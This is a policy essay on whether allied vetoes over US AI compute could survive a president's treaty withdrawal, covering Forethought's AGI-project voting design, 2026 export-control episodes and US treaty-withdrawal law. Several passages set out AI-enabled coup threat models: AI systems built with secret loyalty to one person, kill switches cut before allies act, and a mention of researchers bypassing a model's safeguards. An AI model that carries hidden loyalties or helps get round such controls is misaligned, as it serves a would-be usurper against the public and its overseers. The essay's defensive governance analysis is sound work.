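# Treaty withdrawal as an escape from allied vetoes over AI compute

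## What an allied veto over AI compute is and how a president could escape it

An allied veto over AI compute is an arrangement under which specified uses of one country's AI compute need the consent of one or more allied governments. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Proposals focus on the United States, home of the leading AI companies, and on uses that could change who governs, such as training a model far stronger than anyone else's and putting millions of copies of it to work for one person.

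An allied veto over AI compute is meant to stop a leader from using the computers to seize power at home. But such a veto would normally rest on an international agreement, and US presidents have repeatedly left international agreements on their own authority. A president blocked by the veto could try to leave the agreement and then use the computers.

No allied veto over AI compute exists today, so the only evidence on whether one would hold comes from proposals and from what presidents have done with other agreements.

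### Why control of compute could help a leader seize power

Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and the reluctance of these people has often stopped illegal seizures of power. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI better than the top human experts would remove this dependence. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could secretly build such loyalty into AI systems. Or a small group could keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and political strategy to itself, and so outmatch everyone who might resist.

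The more compute a leader controls, the more AI labour the leader can use. A Forethought paper from April 2025 estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Whoever controls the data centres would control that workforce. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds, a few officials around the president keep the strongest hacking tools, and the president uses them to take over the army's robots and disband the legislature. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems that existed when the paper was published.

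Compute is also the part of AI that outsiders can most easily control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects. Large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can deny others access, their capacity can be measured, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of chip production. They also warn that controls on compute can themselves concentrate power, which is one reason to ask who holds those controls.

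Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, and puts more hope in those that nobody can remove alone. Courts and legislatures can also check a president, but a foreign government is a natural holder for such a safeguard because a president can neither dismiss it nor give it orders. The coup paper lists international cooperation in AI development among its remedies, but it also advises against merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make that necessary. These recommendations are in tension because a shared international project puts what a leader might want to take in one place.

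### The Forethought proposal and its voting arithmetic

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) is the most concrete design to date. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task humans do, and more cheaply. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. It is still worth reading closely because it includes numbers and a draft treaty in plain English, which readers can check against the author's aims.

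The proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", has nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to making advanced chips. Votes follow ownership shares. The US holds 52% and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries that respect the project's rules, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%, though companies that buy in get no vote. Half of the project's compute is in the US and half is in other founding countries.

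Most questions need only a simple majority, so the US decides them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Such decisions include what aims to build into the AI and when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

No single ally has a veto. A major decision needs the support of two thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four can block it. The president therefore needs five of the eight allies to agree. The four Five Eyes partners could block a decision by themselves, and so could the four chip-making countries. The US can block any major decision alone, because the other members together never reach two thirds of the votes.

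The founder test carries nearly all of the protection. Suppose it were missing, and only the two-thirds vote remained. Let *x* be the percentage points of voting shares held by countries that are not founders. The US share of the votes is then

$$\frac{52}{52 + 15 + x}$$

and this is at least two thirds whenever *x* is 11 or less. On the first day, with founders as the only voters, the US would have about 78% of the votes and could pass every major decision alone. Even if all 100 points carried votes, the US would need only 14.7 more, and it could collect them from newer members while all eight founding allies voted no. (The calculation takes the total as the votes that members actually hold. A drafter who wanted unsold shares to count against a proposal would have to write that in.)

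The proposal's summary includes the founder test, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. Amending the treaty and enforcing it both count as major decisions, so the US could block any enforcement action against itself. The draft also has no exit clause to say whether and how a party may leave. These are probably slips in an informal text, but a treaty signed in that form would give the allies very little.

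One of Forethought's arguments for shared control is that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is safer than one picked at random. But if votes are weighted and the US has a 52% share, the US president casts the median vote, so the argument works only if each government has an equal vote.

The proposal does not rely on votes alone to stop the US from defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. It adds two defences. The data centres contain kill switches to which the leadership of every founding member has access. If the engineering allows, each founder also holds part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody can decrypt unless two thirds of the founders agree. Neither defence appears in the draft treaty. Because the US might refuse the kill switches, the proposal also suggests a milder version in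 which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

Intelsat, the organisation that gave the plan its name, is a partial precedent for the US accepting terms like these, though the allied veto there was weak and applied to satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up the shared satellite system in 1964. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European support was necessary. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

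### Legal vetoes and technical vetoes

A legal veto is only a promise or a rule, such as a voting rule, and the computers still run if someone ignores it. A technical veto, such as a kill switch, is built into the chips or software, or comes from where the machines are located, so the computers stop or lose function without allied consent.

Four founding governments might vote against deploying a new model, only for the operator of a data centre in Texas to start it anyway. If the veto is only legal, the model still runs and the governments have grounds for complaint. If they hold the weights in encrypted parts, and no complete copy exists elsewhere, the operator can't run the model. A kill switch falls between these cases, because the model runs until someone abroad presses the switch and the signal arrives. This is weaker than it sounds, since a president who wants the machines only has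 to cut the connection before the allies notice, decide and act.

A president cannot easily enforce an order at a data centre in Japan or the Netherlands, so placing half of the compute abroad limits how much a president can seize, though it does not protect the half at home.

Sastry and colleagues discuss two building blocks for a technical veto: remote enforcement through the hardware, and control of risky training runs by several parties. They caution that methods of governing compute differ greatly in readiness and some still need basic research.

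Withdrawal, meaning permanent exit from an agreement, is enough to end a legal veto, but a technical veto stays in place until someone removes or bypasses the lock. Drafters should therefore check whether each clause would still have any effect once the US had left.

### Where the allies stood in 2026

During 2026 the US government was deciding what its allies could use, the reverse of an allied veto. On 12 June it sent the AI company Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from the company's two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban extended to the company's own foreign employees, and the directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality,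 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the episode to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed one model's safeguards. Fable 5, the general-use version, returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went first to approved US organisations while talks about foreign partners continued. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. A diplomat from the United Arab Emirates told the outlet that trusted partners should have a part in the process rather than simply have controls imposed on them.

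European officials drew a similar lesson. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, called the cutoff "another wake-up call", as quoted in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government was willing to abruptly and arbitrarily cut off all foreign use of the best American models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, in July, the administration was also choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

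Even the closest allies were not assured a role in testing new AI models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported in September that the White House wanted to review new models before British government testers received them. By 11 October the White House had dropped its request that companies hold the models back from Britain, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

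Chips followed the same pattern. In November the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the US.

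Washington might still accept an allied veto in some circumstances. The June ban lasted 18 days, and the October reversal favored Britain. But allied access depended on the administration's discretion throughout, and a government used to granting and withdrawing permission will not readily start asking for it. The June order also suggests how a veto might fail. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but complied the same day. If a president ordered American companies to disregard an allied veto, they would be in the same position.

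### Four ways to escape

A president who wanted to use compute that an allied veto protects would have four routes.

| Route | Example | What happens to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful withdrawal | The president gives six months' written notice, as the exit clause requires, and orders the forbidden training run the day after it expires. | It ends. |
| Suspension | The president declares that the US will stop honouring the veto until an emergency is over, and keeps its seat on the board. | It is on hold, if the law allows suspension. |
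| Staying in while not complying | US officials go on attending meetings while a contractor runs the forbidden job under the name of routine testing. | It still binds, and the US is breaking it. |
| Taking physical control | Federal officers occupy the data centres on US soil and cut the lines to the allies' kill switches. | It may still bind, but the allies have lost their hold on those machines. |

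Withdrawal may be the most dangerous of these to a legal veto, though it looks the mildest. Breaking an agreement openly requires many people to knowingly take part in something illegal, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to the press. After a lawful withdrawal, nobody has to break the agreement. The same applies to AI systems. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law, so that they refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. A system trained this way might refuse to help evade a treaty that is still in force, but it would lose that reason to refuse once the treaty had lawfully ended.

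To withdraw, a president must give the allies written notice and then wait out a notice period before the US is legally free. During that period the US must still comply, and the allies have a chance to respond. Suspension could shorten the wait. Quiet non-compliance avoids it altogether for as long as the allies fail to notice, so a president could escape a veto without inspection this way, however well its exit clause is drafted.

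Physical control is the route that threatens a technical veto, and Forethought proposed kill switches and split weights with that route in mind. A president could also combine routes, giving notice of withdrawal so that officials and companies feel safe cooperating, and sending engineers to work on the locks while the notice period runs. Laws that make withdrawal harder address the first route and perhaps the second, but not the other two.

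### Why the danger is often a successor

A leader who already planned to seize power with AI would have little reason to sign an agreement that would make that harder. The president who signs is therefore likely to be less dangerous than average, and a later president is more likely to test the veto. In the Forethought draft, the first treaty is an interim arrangement that could last until 2045. If a president signed it in 2027, there would be five presidential elections before 2045, and the compute under the veto would probably be worth far more by then than at signing.

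The same gap in time explains why anyone might sign. Forethought argues that while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders have good reason to want strong protections, because that person might be a rival. That reason fades once a particular person is in office and has access to the compute. A signing president who takes the argument seriously should want an exit that is hard for the next president to use, and must accept that it will be just as hard to use during their own term.

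But signing does not prove good intentions. Under the January proposal, the US would have plenty of ordinary reasons to join, including shared costs and a secure supply of chips, and allies would probably add threats, such as refusing to sell chipmaking equipment. A president could sign for those reasons and reconsider when AGI arrived. The coup paper predicts that many people who might seize power would be opportunists of this kind, who would act only if an opening appeared.

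Presidents sometimes keep to a predecessor's bargain even when it reduces their control. The 1964 Intelsat agreements committed the US to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973, two presidents after Kennedy, who had launched the plan, and under them the US accepted a 40% cap on its votes. Forethought notes that the US had expected to lose its dominant position. But nobody could have used a communications satellite to take over a country, so Intelsat is poor evidence of what a president would do if an agreement were the last obstacle to staying in power.

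## Who can take the United States out of a treaty

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president makes a treaty, known as an Article II treaty, with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Constitution has no rule on how such a treaty ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), written by lawyers who advise Congress, reports general agreement that the president is the one who tells foreign governments that the US is leaving. The dispute is over who decides to leave.

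How well an allied veto over compute restrains a president depends heavily on who can withdraw the United States from the treaty. If the president alone decides, the person the veto restrains can also escape it by withdrawing. If Congress must agree, a president who wants the computers has to win a vote there while the veto is still in force.

### From shared decisions to presidential ones

The founders disagreed about who could end or suspend a treaty. In 1791 James Madison wondered in a letter whether the president and Senate could end a treaty with Britain or whether the whole legislature had to take part. He did not mention a president acting alone. Two years later, in an argument over the alliance with France, Alexander Hamilton wrote that a president could suspend a treaty without anyone's approval. Madison answered that a president had no more right to suspend a treaty than to suspend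 any other law.

Congress ended the alliance with France through an act of 7 July 1798, signed by President Adams, which declared that four treaties with France no longer bound the US. Thomas Jefferson, then vice president, took this as proof that only the legislature could end a treaty, and put the rule in his manual of parliamentary procedure. But the act is an unusual precedent, because Congress has never again tried to end a treaty directly by statute, without leaving the president to give notice. It was also one of several acts that authorised a limited naval war with France, so it may show only that Congress can cancel treaties when it goes to war. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee read it that way in 1856.

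For the rest of the 19th century, presidents and legislators usually acted together but never settled on one procedure. In 1846 President Polk asked Congress for authority to end an agreement with Britain over the Oregon territory. Congress let him do so "at his discretion", and Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that the president now had a duty to conform to Congress's decision. In 1855 President Pierce got approval from the Senate alone to end a navigation treaty with Denmark. In 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, President Lincoln gave Britain notice that the US was ending an agreement limiting warships on the Great Lakes, and Congress approved afterwards.

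In 1899 the McKinley administration cancelled some articles of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without approval from Congress, before or after. The Coolidge administration did the same in 1927 with a smuggling convention with Mexico. The government's lawyers were unsure about the practice. A State Department memorandum of 1909 called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method, and in November 1936 the acting secretary of state told Franklin Roosevelt that the question was in a "somewhat confused state". The administration still ended a commercial treaty with Italy a month later.

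Presidents' unilateral exits from treaties multiplied under Roosevelt and became the norm over the century. Some of these treaties had no exit clause, including a protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations that the US left in 2005. Congress still sometimes took the lead, as in 1986, when it required the Reagan administration to end an air services agreement with apartheid South Africa, and the administration complied. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed nothing formally opposing a president's exit from a particular treaty until 2023, when it legislated to keep the US in NATO.

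### Goldwater v. Carter

Only one dispute over treaty withdrawal has reached the Supreme Court. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out the facts in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). In December 1954 the US signed a mutual defence treaty with the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan. The treaty was to last indefinitely, but either party could end it one year after giving notice. The People's Republic in Beijing later made ending the treaty a condition of full diplomatic relations with the US.

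In September 1978 Congress passed the Dole-Stone Amendment, which stated its view that the president should consult it before any policy change affecting the treaty with Taiwan. On 15 December President Carter announced that the US would recognise Beijing on 1 January 1979 and end the treaty. Members of Congress sued on 22 December. The next day the State Department sent Taiwan formal notice that the treaty would end on 1 January 1980.

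The plaintiffs were eight senators, one former senator and sixteen members of the House, led by Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican. In his *Speech on the Termination of the Sino-American Mutual Defense Treaty*, Goldwater argued that a president acting alone could not cancel a treaty or even give valid notice of leaving one.

#### The district court rules for Congress

District Judge Oliver Gasch first dismissed the suit on 6 June 1979 for lack of standing, the requirement that a person who sues has suffered a concrete injury that a court can remedy. He thought that resolutions then before the Senate might settle the matter without a court. Within hours, the Senate voted 59 to 35 for wording by Senator Harry Byrd, which stated that ending any mutual defence treaty required the Senate's approval. Senators then argued over whether Byrd's wording would cover the Taiwan treaty or only later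 ones, and they never took a final vote.

This half-finished step was enough to change Gasch's mind. On 17 October he held in *Goldwater v. Carter* that Carter's notice had no effect unless two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses approved it, and he barred the secretary of state from acting on it. He reasoned that the "party" entitled to leave under the exit clause was the US, not the president. But he limited the ruling to cases like this one, which involved an important defence treaty with a faithful ally that had not broken its terms.

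#### The appeals court rules for the president

The appeals court heard the case on 13 November and reversed Gasch 17 days later. Of its seven judges, four held that Carter had acted lawfully and two found that the plaintiffs had no standing. The seventh, Judge George MacKinnon, agreed that the plaintiffs could sue but thought only an act of Congress could end the treaty.

The four judges in the majority ruled narrowly, relying on a combination of facts. The most important was that the treaty's exit clause set no conditions and did not specify who had to act for the US. The Senate had also reserved no role in ending the treaty when it consented to it, and Carter had stopped recognising the government with which the US had signed it. The D.C. Circuit expressly left open whether a president could take the US out of NATO, where no such change of recognition was involved, and whether the Senate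 could reserve a role in ending a treaty when it consents to it. MacKinnon, in *Senator Barry Goldwater v. James Earl Carter, President of the United States*, called the decision "obviously expedient" because it gave the president an absolute power while trying not to set a precedent.

On standing, the judges disagreed about what Congress could have done. Chief Judge Skelly Wright pointed out that neither house had taken a final vote against Carter, so the plaintiffs' real dispute was with their own colleagues. The majority answered that no vote would have helped, because Carter believed he could act alone and could have ignored a resolution. It added that the plaintiffs claimed one third of the Senate plus one member could block an exit, a minority too small to bring a resolution to the floor.

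#### The Supreme Court dismisses the case

On 13 December 1979, the Supreme Court voted six to three to dismiss *Goldwater v. Carter* without hearing oral argument. The order came with four separate statements and no majority opinion.

| Justices | What they wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | Dismissal | A political question, which judges should leave to the president and Congress |
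| Powell | Dismissal | Too early, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter |
| Marshall | Dismissal | None given |
| Blackmun, White | A full hearing | The issues were too serious to decide without one |
| Brennan | A ruling for Carter | The president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise |

Justice Rehnquist argued that the Constitution governs how the Senate helps to make a treaty but has no rule on ending one, and that different treaties may call for different procedures, so judges had no legal standard to apply. He added that Congress has its own means of resisting a president. He also distinguished the case from the Supreme Court's 1952 decision on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, in which private companies had sued over an action with profound effects at home, whereas the effects of ending the Taiwan treaty were, as far as he could tell, "entirely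 external to the United States".

In Goldwater v. Carter, Justice Rehnquist reasoned that ending a defence treaty was a political question, partly because its effects were entirely outside the United States. It would be hard to say the same of a withdrawal that let data centres in Texas carry out a training run the treaty had forbidden. So even on Rehnquist's reasoning, withdrawal from a compute agreement might be more suitable for a court to decide than withdrawal from a defence treaty.

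Justice Powell rejected the political-question argument. He argued that if a president announced that a treaty was in force although the Senate had rejected it, Rehnquist's reasoning would make that a political question too, even though the Constitution plainly answers it. Powell thought that courts could use ordinary legal interpretation to decide who may end a treaty, and would have a duty to do so if Congress formally challenged the president. Until then, he saw no conflict to resolve.

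Brennan agreed that courts could decide who holds the power. He would have upheld Carter's action, but only because the defence treaty depended on recognising Taiwan's government as the legitimate government of China, and the president was entitled to withdraw that recognition.

The case therefore did not settle who can end a treaty. The Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's ruling and ordered the district court to dismiss the complaint, so neither lower court's decision survives as precedent. Four justices, one short of a majority, called the issue a political question. Only Brennan voted on the merits, and his reasoning would not help a president leave an agreement with allies whose governments the US still recognised.

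The treaty nevertheless ended on schedule, as Carter wanted. When a court declines to decide, the notice period keeps running. The plaintiffs also had more time to get a ruling than they would in many other cases. Gasch ruled 298 days after the notice. If the notice period had been six months instead of a year, the treaty would have ended in June 1979, before any judge had ruled on Carter's power to end it.

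### The arguments about who decides

Because no binding precedent exists, the answer depends on constitutional arguments. The arguments made in the Taiwan case are still current, and a president who wanted to leave a compute agreement could use them.

#### The president as sole organ

The case for the president starts from the Constitution, which lists the powers of Congress one by one but gives the president "the executive Power" without defining it. That power includes conducting relations with foreign governments, and so deciding whether to stay in a treaty. In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. Since nobody else received the power to end treaties, the president must have it. The D.C. Circuit largely accepted this argument and held that the president's role includes making policy on treaties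 as well as announcing it.

Gasch had disputed the inference that because the president conducts foreign relations, he also decides foreign policy. The president may be the only person who speaks for the US abroad, he wrote, but is not the only person who makes its foreign policy. Congress declares war, regulates foreign trade and pays for the armed forces. The 1936 case is also weaker support than it looks, because the president there was acting with authority from Congress as well as his own. Making a treaty is part of conducting foreign relations too, yet it requires the Senate's consent. So the president's role in foreign relations does not by itself show that he can withdraw from a treaty on his own. That conclusion also requires a reason to treat leaving a treaty differently from joining one.

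#### The analogy with dismissing officials

The rules on appointing and dismissing officials may provide that reason. The clause that requires the Senate's consent to treaties also requires its consent to the appointment of ambassadors and other senior officers. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss an executive officer without the Senate's consent. By the same reasoning, the Senate's power to consent to a treaty need not give it a say in ending one.

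The usual reply is that presidents dismiss subordinates to control how the law is carried out, whereas ending a treaty removes the law. Gasch therefore thought the two powers were not comparable. He seems right if the analogy is meant to prove that presidents can end treaties. But the appeals court used it only to show that a rule for making something does not automatically apply to undoing it, and the analogy works for that purpose.

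#### Treaties as supreme law

The strongest textual argument for Congress comes from Article VI, which makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land" alongside the Constitution and federal statutes. A president cannot repeal a statute alone and has a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. If a treaty is law in the same sense, the president cannot repeal it alone either. MacKinnon concluded that ending a treaty requires a formal act of Congress. He relied on the clause that lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out every power the Constitution gives the government.

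Defenders of the president's power to withdraw alone argue that being "supreme law" does not make a treaty the same as a statute. They say Article VI exists to make state judges follow federal law and doesn't specify how each kind of law ends. Treaties and statutes are also made differently, since Congress can pass a statute over the president's veto but nobody can make a president ratify a treaty.

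Their second reply, for treaties with an exit clause, is that the Senate consents to the clause when it consents to the treaty, so a president who gives notice is carrying out the treaty. Gasch answered that the clause gives the right to the US and not to the president, which leaves the original question of who acts for the US.

Gasch also argued that a president who cannot amend a treaty alone should not be able to cancel it alone, since cancelling changes more. The appeals court replied that an amended treaty still binds the country to others, while leaving one frees it. This reflects an old assumption that foreign commitments are dangerous and leaving them is safe. The judges were thinking of mutual defence treaties that might draw the country into a war. They worried that if withdrawal required two thirds of the Senate, one third plus one could trap the US in an obligation it needed to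 escape. An allied veto over compute reverses the assumption, because the danger comes when the US is free of the commitment, so a drafter might want a Senate minority to be able to block withdrawal.

#### The mirror principle

The legal scholar Harold Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) proposes a general rule based on the case for Congress. Under this "mirror principle", leaving an agreement takes as much approval from legislators as joining it did, except in unusual circumstances. A president could therefore withdraw without legislators' approval only from an agreement lawfully joined that way.

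Koh draws partly on older American cases holding that only a treaty or statute made with comparable participation by legislators can supersede a treaty within US law. He also draws on the Brexit litigation, in which the UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed Parliament's approval before giving notice to leave the European Union, and on a South African ruling that the government needed parliamentary approval to leave the International Criminal Court. The South African government revoked its notice of withdrawal after that ruling.

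Critics object that the president may sometimes need to leave an agreement quickly, and that presidents will sign fewer agreements if their successors cannot easily leave. Koh allows an exception for real emergencies but thinks the second point supports his view, because other governments offer more to a president whose successors cannot easily break the deal. Likewise, allies would give up less money or fewer chips in return for a veto that the next president could cancel by letter.

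The foreign cases give the mirror principle weaker support, because the British judges relied on the fact that leaving the EU would remove rights that Parliament had put into British law, and the South African judges relied on their own country's constitution. In the US, the principle conflicts with decades of practice. The appeals court also held in 1979 that the Constitution does not require a treaty to end the way it began, though that ruling was later thrown out. No US court has adopted the principle as a general rule, and Koh himself presents it as a challenge to the conventional wisdom among legal academics.

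### How practice became the rule

Much of that conventional wisdom rests on an argument from history. Curtis Bradley's 2014 article *Treaty Termination and Historical Gloss* describes how people agreed through the 19th century that Congress had to take part in ending a treaty, and how that agreement broke down early in the 20th. The Constitution is unclear about who can end a treaty, and where it is unclear, courts give weight to how presidents and Congress have long behaved. Presidents have repeatedly withdrawn from treaties without Congress, and Congress has mostly let them. On this argument, that practice has given presidents the power to withdraw on their own, or is at least good evidence that they always had it.

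In Goldwater v. Carter (1979), the two sides disagreed about how past treaties had ended. As Judge MacKinnon recounts, Carter's lawyers counted 26 terminations by presidents, 13 of them without Congress, and 11 of those 13 since the First World War. The plaintiffs counted at least 52 treaties or parts of treaties that had ended with legislators' approval. Judges MacKinnon and Gasch both thought joint action was the dominant practice. The D.C. Circuit found the record inconclusive but noted that no one had shown it a treaty that stayed in force against a president's wishes.

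Practice has shifted heavily towards presidents since 1979. The US has ended dozens of treaties since then, and the president acted alone in almost every case. Koh replies that Congress's silence counts as consent only if it knew about the exit and had reason to object. Most of these treaties were uncontroversial, and when Koh was writing no general law required presidents to tell Congress about an exit. Inferring the law from long practice would also have given the opposite answer in 1899. If long practice makes the law, McKinley's exit was legally doubtful when he made it and became accepted because later presidents did the same.

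#### The Restatement

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts often consult. Its *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018) states that, "according to established practice", a president may suspend or end US treaty commitments and withdraw from treaties.

Koh stresses the rule's limits. It covers only exits that follow the treaty's terms or otherwise comply with international law, and it does not suggest that Congress or the Senate lacks power to restrict a president's choice. The notes to the rule add that practice supports a president's power to act alone but does not show that the power is the president's exclusively. The Congressional Research Service describes much the same position as the apparent prevailing view among scholars: a president may leave a treaty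 if the treaty or international law allows it and Congress has not expressly forbidden it.

#### The NAFTA opinion

The executive branch treats legal opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) as binding on itself, though courts and Congress need not follow them. During President Trump's first term, the White House asked OLC whether he could withdraw the United States from the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) without Congress. OLC's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement*, dated 17 October 2018, concluded that he could.

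NAFTA was a congressional-executive agreement, meaning that ordinary majorities of both houses had approved it. Some scholars argue that presidents have less freedom to leave these agreements than Article II treaties, because Congress as a whole approved them and they often concern trade, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Bradley (2018) disagrees in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, arguing that if a president can end an Article II treaty alone, there is no persuasive reason to treat these agreements differently.

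OLC took the same line, in four steps:

1. A president's duty to execute the laws includes executing treaties, and therefore their exit clauses.
2. As the voice of the US abroad, the president also decides whether and when to use its right to leave.
3. The same reasoning covers an agreement that Congress approved by statute.
4. NAFTA let any party leave on six months' notice, and Congress had approved it in 1993 without limiting the president's use of that right.

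In 1993 President Clinton told Congress that he would give notice of withdrawal if Canada or Mexico left the side agreements on labour and the environment. He promised to consult Congress thoroughly first. He did not suggest that he would need its approval, and OLC counted that in the president's favour.

Passing a compute agreement as a trade deal could make it easy to leave. Congress approved NAFTA under a fast-track procedure, and the law behind that procedure required every agreement to allow withdrawal. After an initial period, the required notice could be no longer than six months.

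The public first saw the 2018 opinion more than two years later, according to *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* (Klehm, 2020). A future president's lawyers might likewise approve leaving a treaty to escape an allied veto long before the allies learned of it. The 2018 opinion applies only where Congress has not limited the exit procedure, but in 2020 OLC went further and claimed that Congress cannot limit that procedure at all.

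### What a designer should assume

Anyone designing an allied veto agreement should assume that a president can leave it when Congress has said nothing about leaving. This applies to both Article II treaties and congressional-executive agreements. If the president joined without Congress, a president could normally leave without Congress too, even under the mirror principle.

A president could rely on OLC's opinion, the Restatement and decades of practice from the first day, while the allies would need a court to rule for them before the notice period ran out. Koh may have the better reading of the Constitution, and a court may one day adopt it, but designers are safer assuming that the president can withdraw alone. If they are wrong, they will have added some unnecessary safeguards, whereas wrongly assuming the opposite could let the veto disappear just when a president wants to use the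 computers.

Forethought's draft treaty has no exit clause, but this would not reliably stop a president from withdrawing. In 2005, the president withdrew the US from the consular protocol, which had no exit clause either. Without a clause, it would be harder to argue that the Senate had already consented to the exit, and leaving might breach international law, but the president could still send notice of withdrawal.

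It is more useful to have Congress address withdrawal explicitly. The appeals court in 1979, the Restatement and the NAFTA opinion all left room for a different answer if legislators had restricted withdrawal. The Senate could attach a condition when it consents to a treaty, or Congress could write one into the law approving an agreement. The best time to get either is before the US joins, while the president still needs the votes.

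## How presidents left the ABM, INF, Open Skies and Iran agreements

Between 2001 and 2020, presidents took the United States out of four major security agreements without a vote in Congress. Three were Article II treaties: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies. The fourth, the Iran nuclear deal, was a political commitment, which creates no obligation in international law.

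The ABM and INF treaties are the closest precedents for an allied veto over compute, because both stopped the US from building or testing technology it could otherwise have built. A drafter can use all four cases to see how much an agreement slows a president who has decided to leave, but not to estimate how often presidents want to leave, because a president chose to leave in every case.

### The ABM Treaty: six months' notice, exactly as written

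The US and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It barred both countries from building a nationwide defence against long-range ballistic missiles, and from developing or testing such defences at sea, in the air or in space. The idea was that if one side could shield itself, the other would build more missiles to get through.

The treaty had no end date. Its exit clause, which Wachtel quotes in full in *Revisiting Goldwater v. Carter*, gave each party the right to leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The party had to give six months' notice and name the events, but nobody else had a right to check whether they were extraordinary.

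President George W. Bush's administration looked for a way to leave the ABM Treaty well before it gave notice. In July 2001 it announced that its missile defence plans would conflict with the treaty within months. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later said that officials had spent most of the year looking for a way for the US and Russia to leave together. According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had been ready to amend the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only leaving it.

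Congress came closest to resisting the ABM withdrawal before Bush gave notice. On 7 September 2001 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 13 to 12, on party lines, to bar spending on missile defence work that the treaty prohibited. The president could ask for an exception, and Congress would then have 30 days to vote on the money. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said the rule would apply even if the US left the treaty. The September 11 attacks came four days later, and on 19 September Levin took the rule out of the bill. Boese, in *Democrats Withdraw Missile Defense Restrictions*, quotes Levin as calling it "the wrong time for divisive debate on issues of national defense". The attacks therefore led him to drop the only restriction that could have outlasted withdrawal, three months before Bush used the exit clause.

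Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, give the events behind the decision in one paragraph. According to the notes, governments and other groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, some had recently shown that they would use such weapons against the US, and several states were developing long-range missiles. The treaty did not restrict defences against airliners, which the September 11 attackers had used. Senator Joe Biden told reporters that the threats Bush often cited did not meet the withdrawal clause's test, but he doubted that winning this "nice legal argument" would stop the president in practice.

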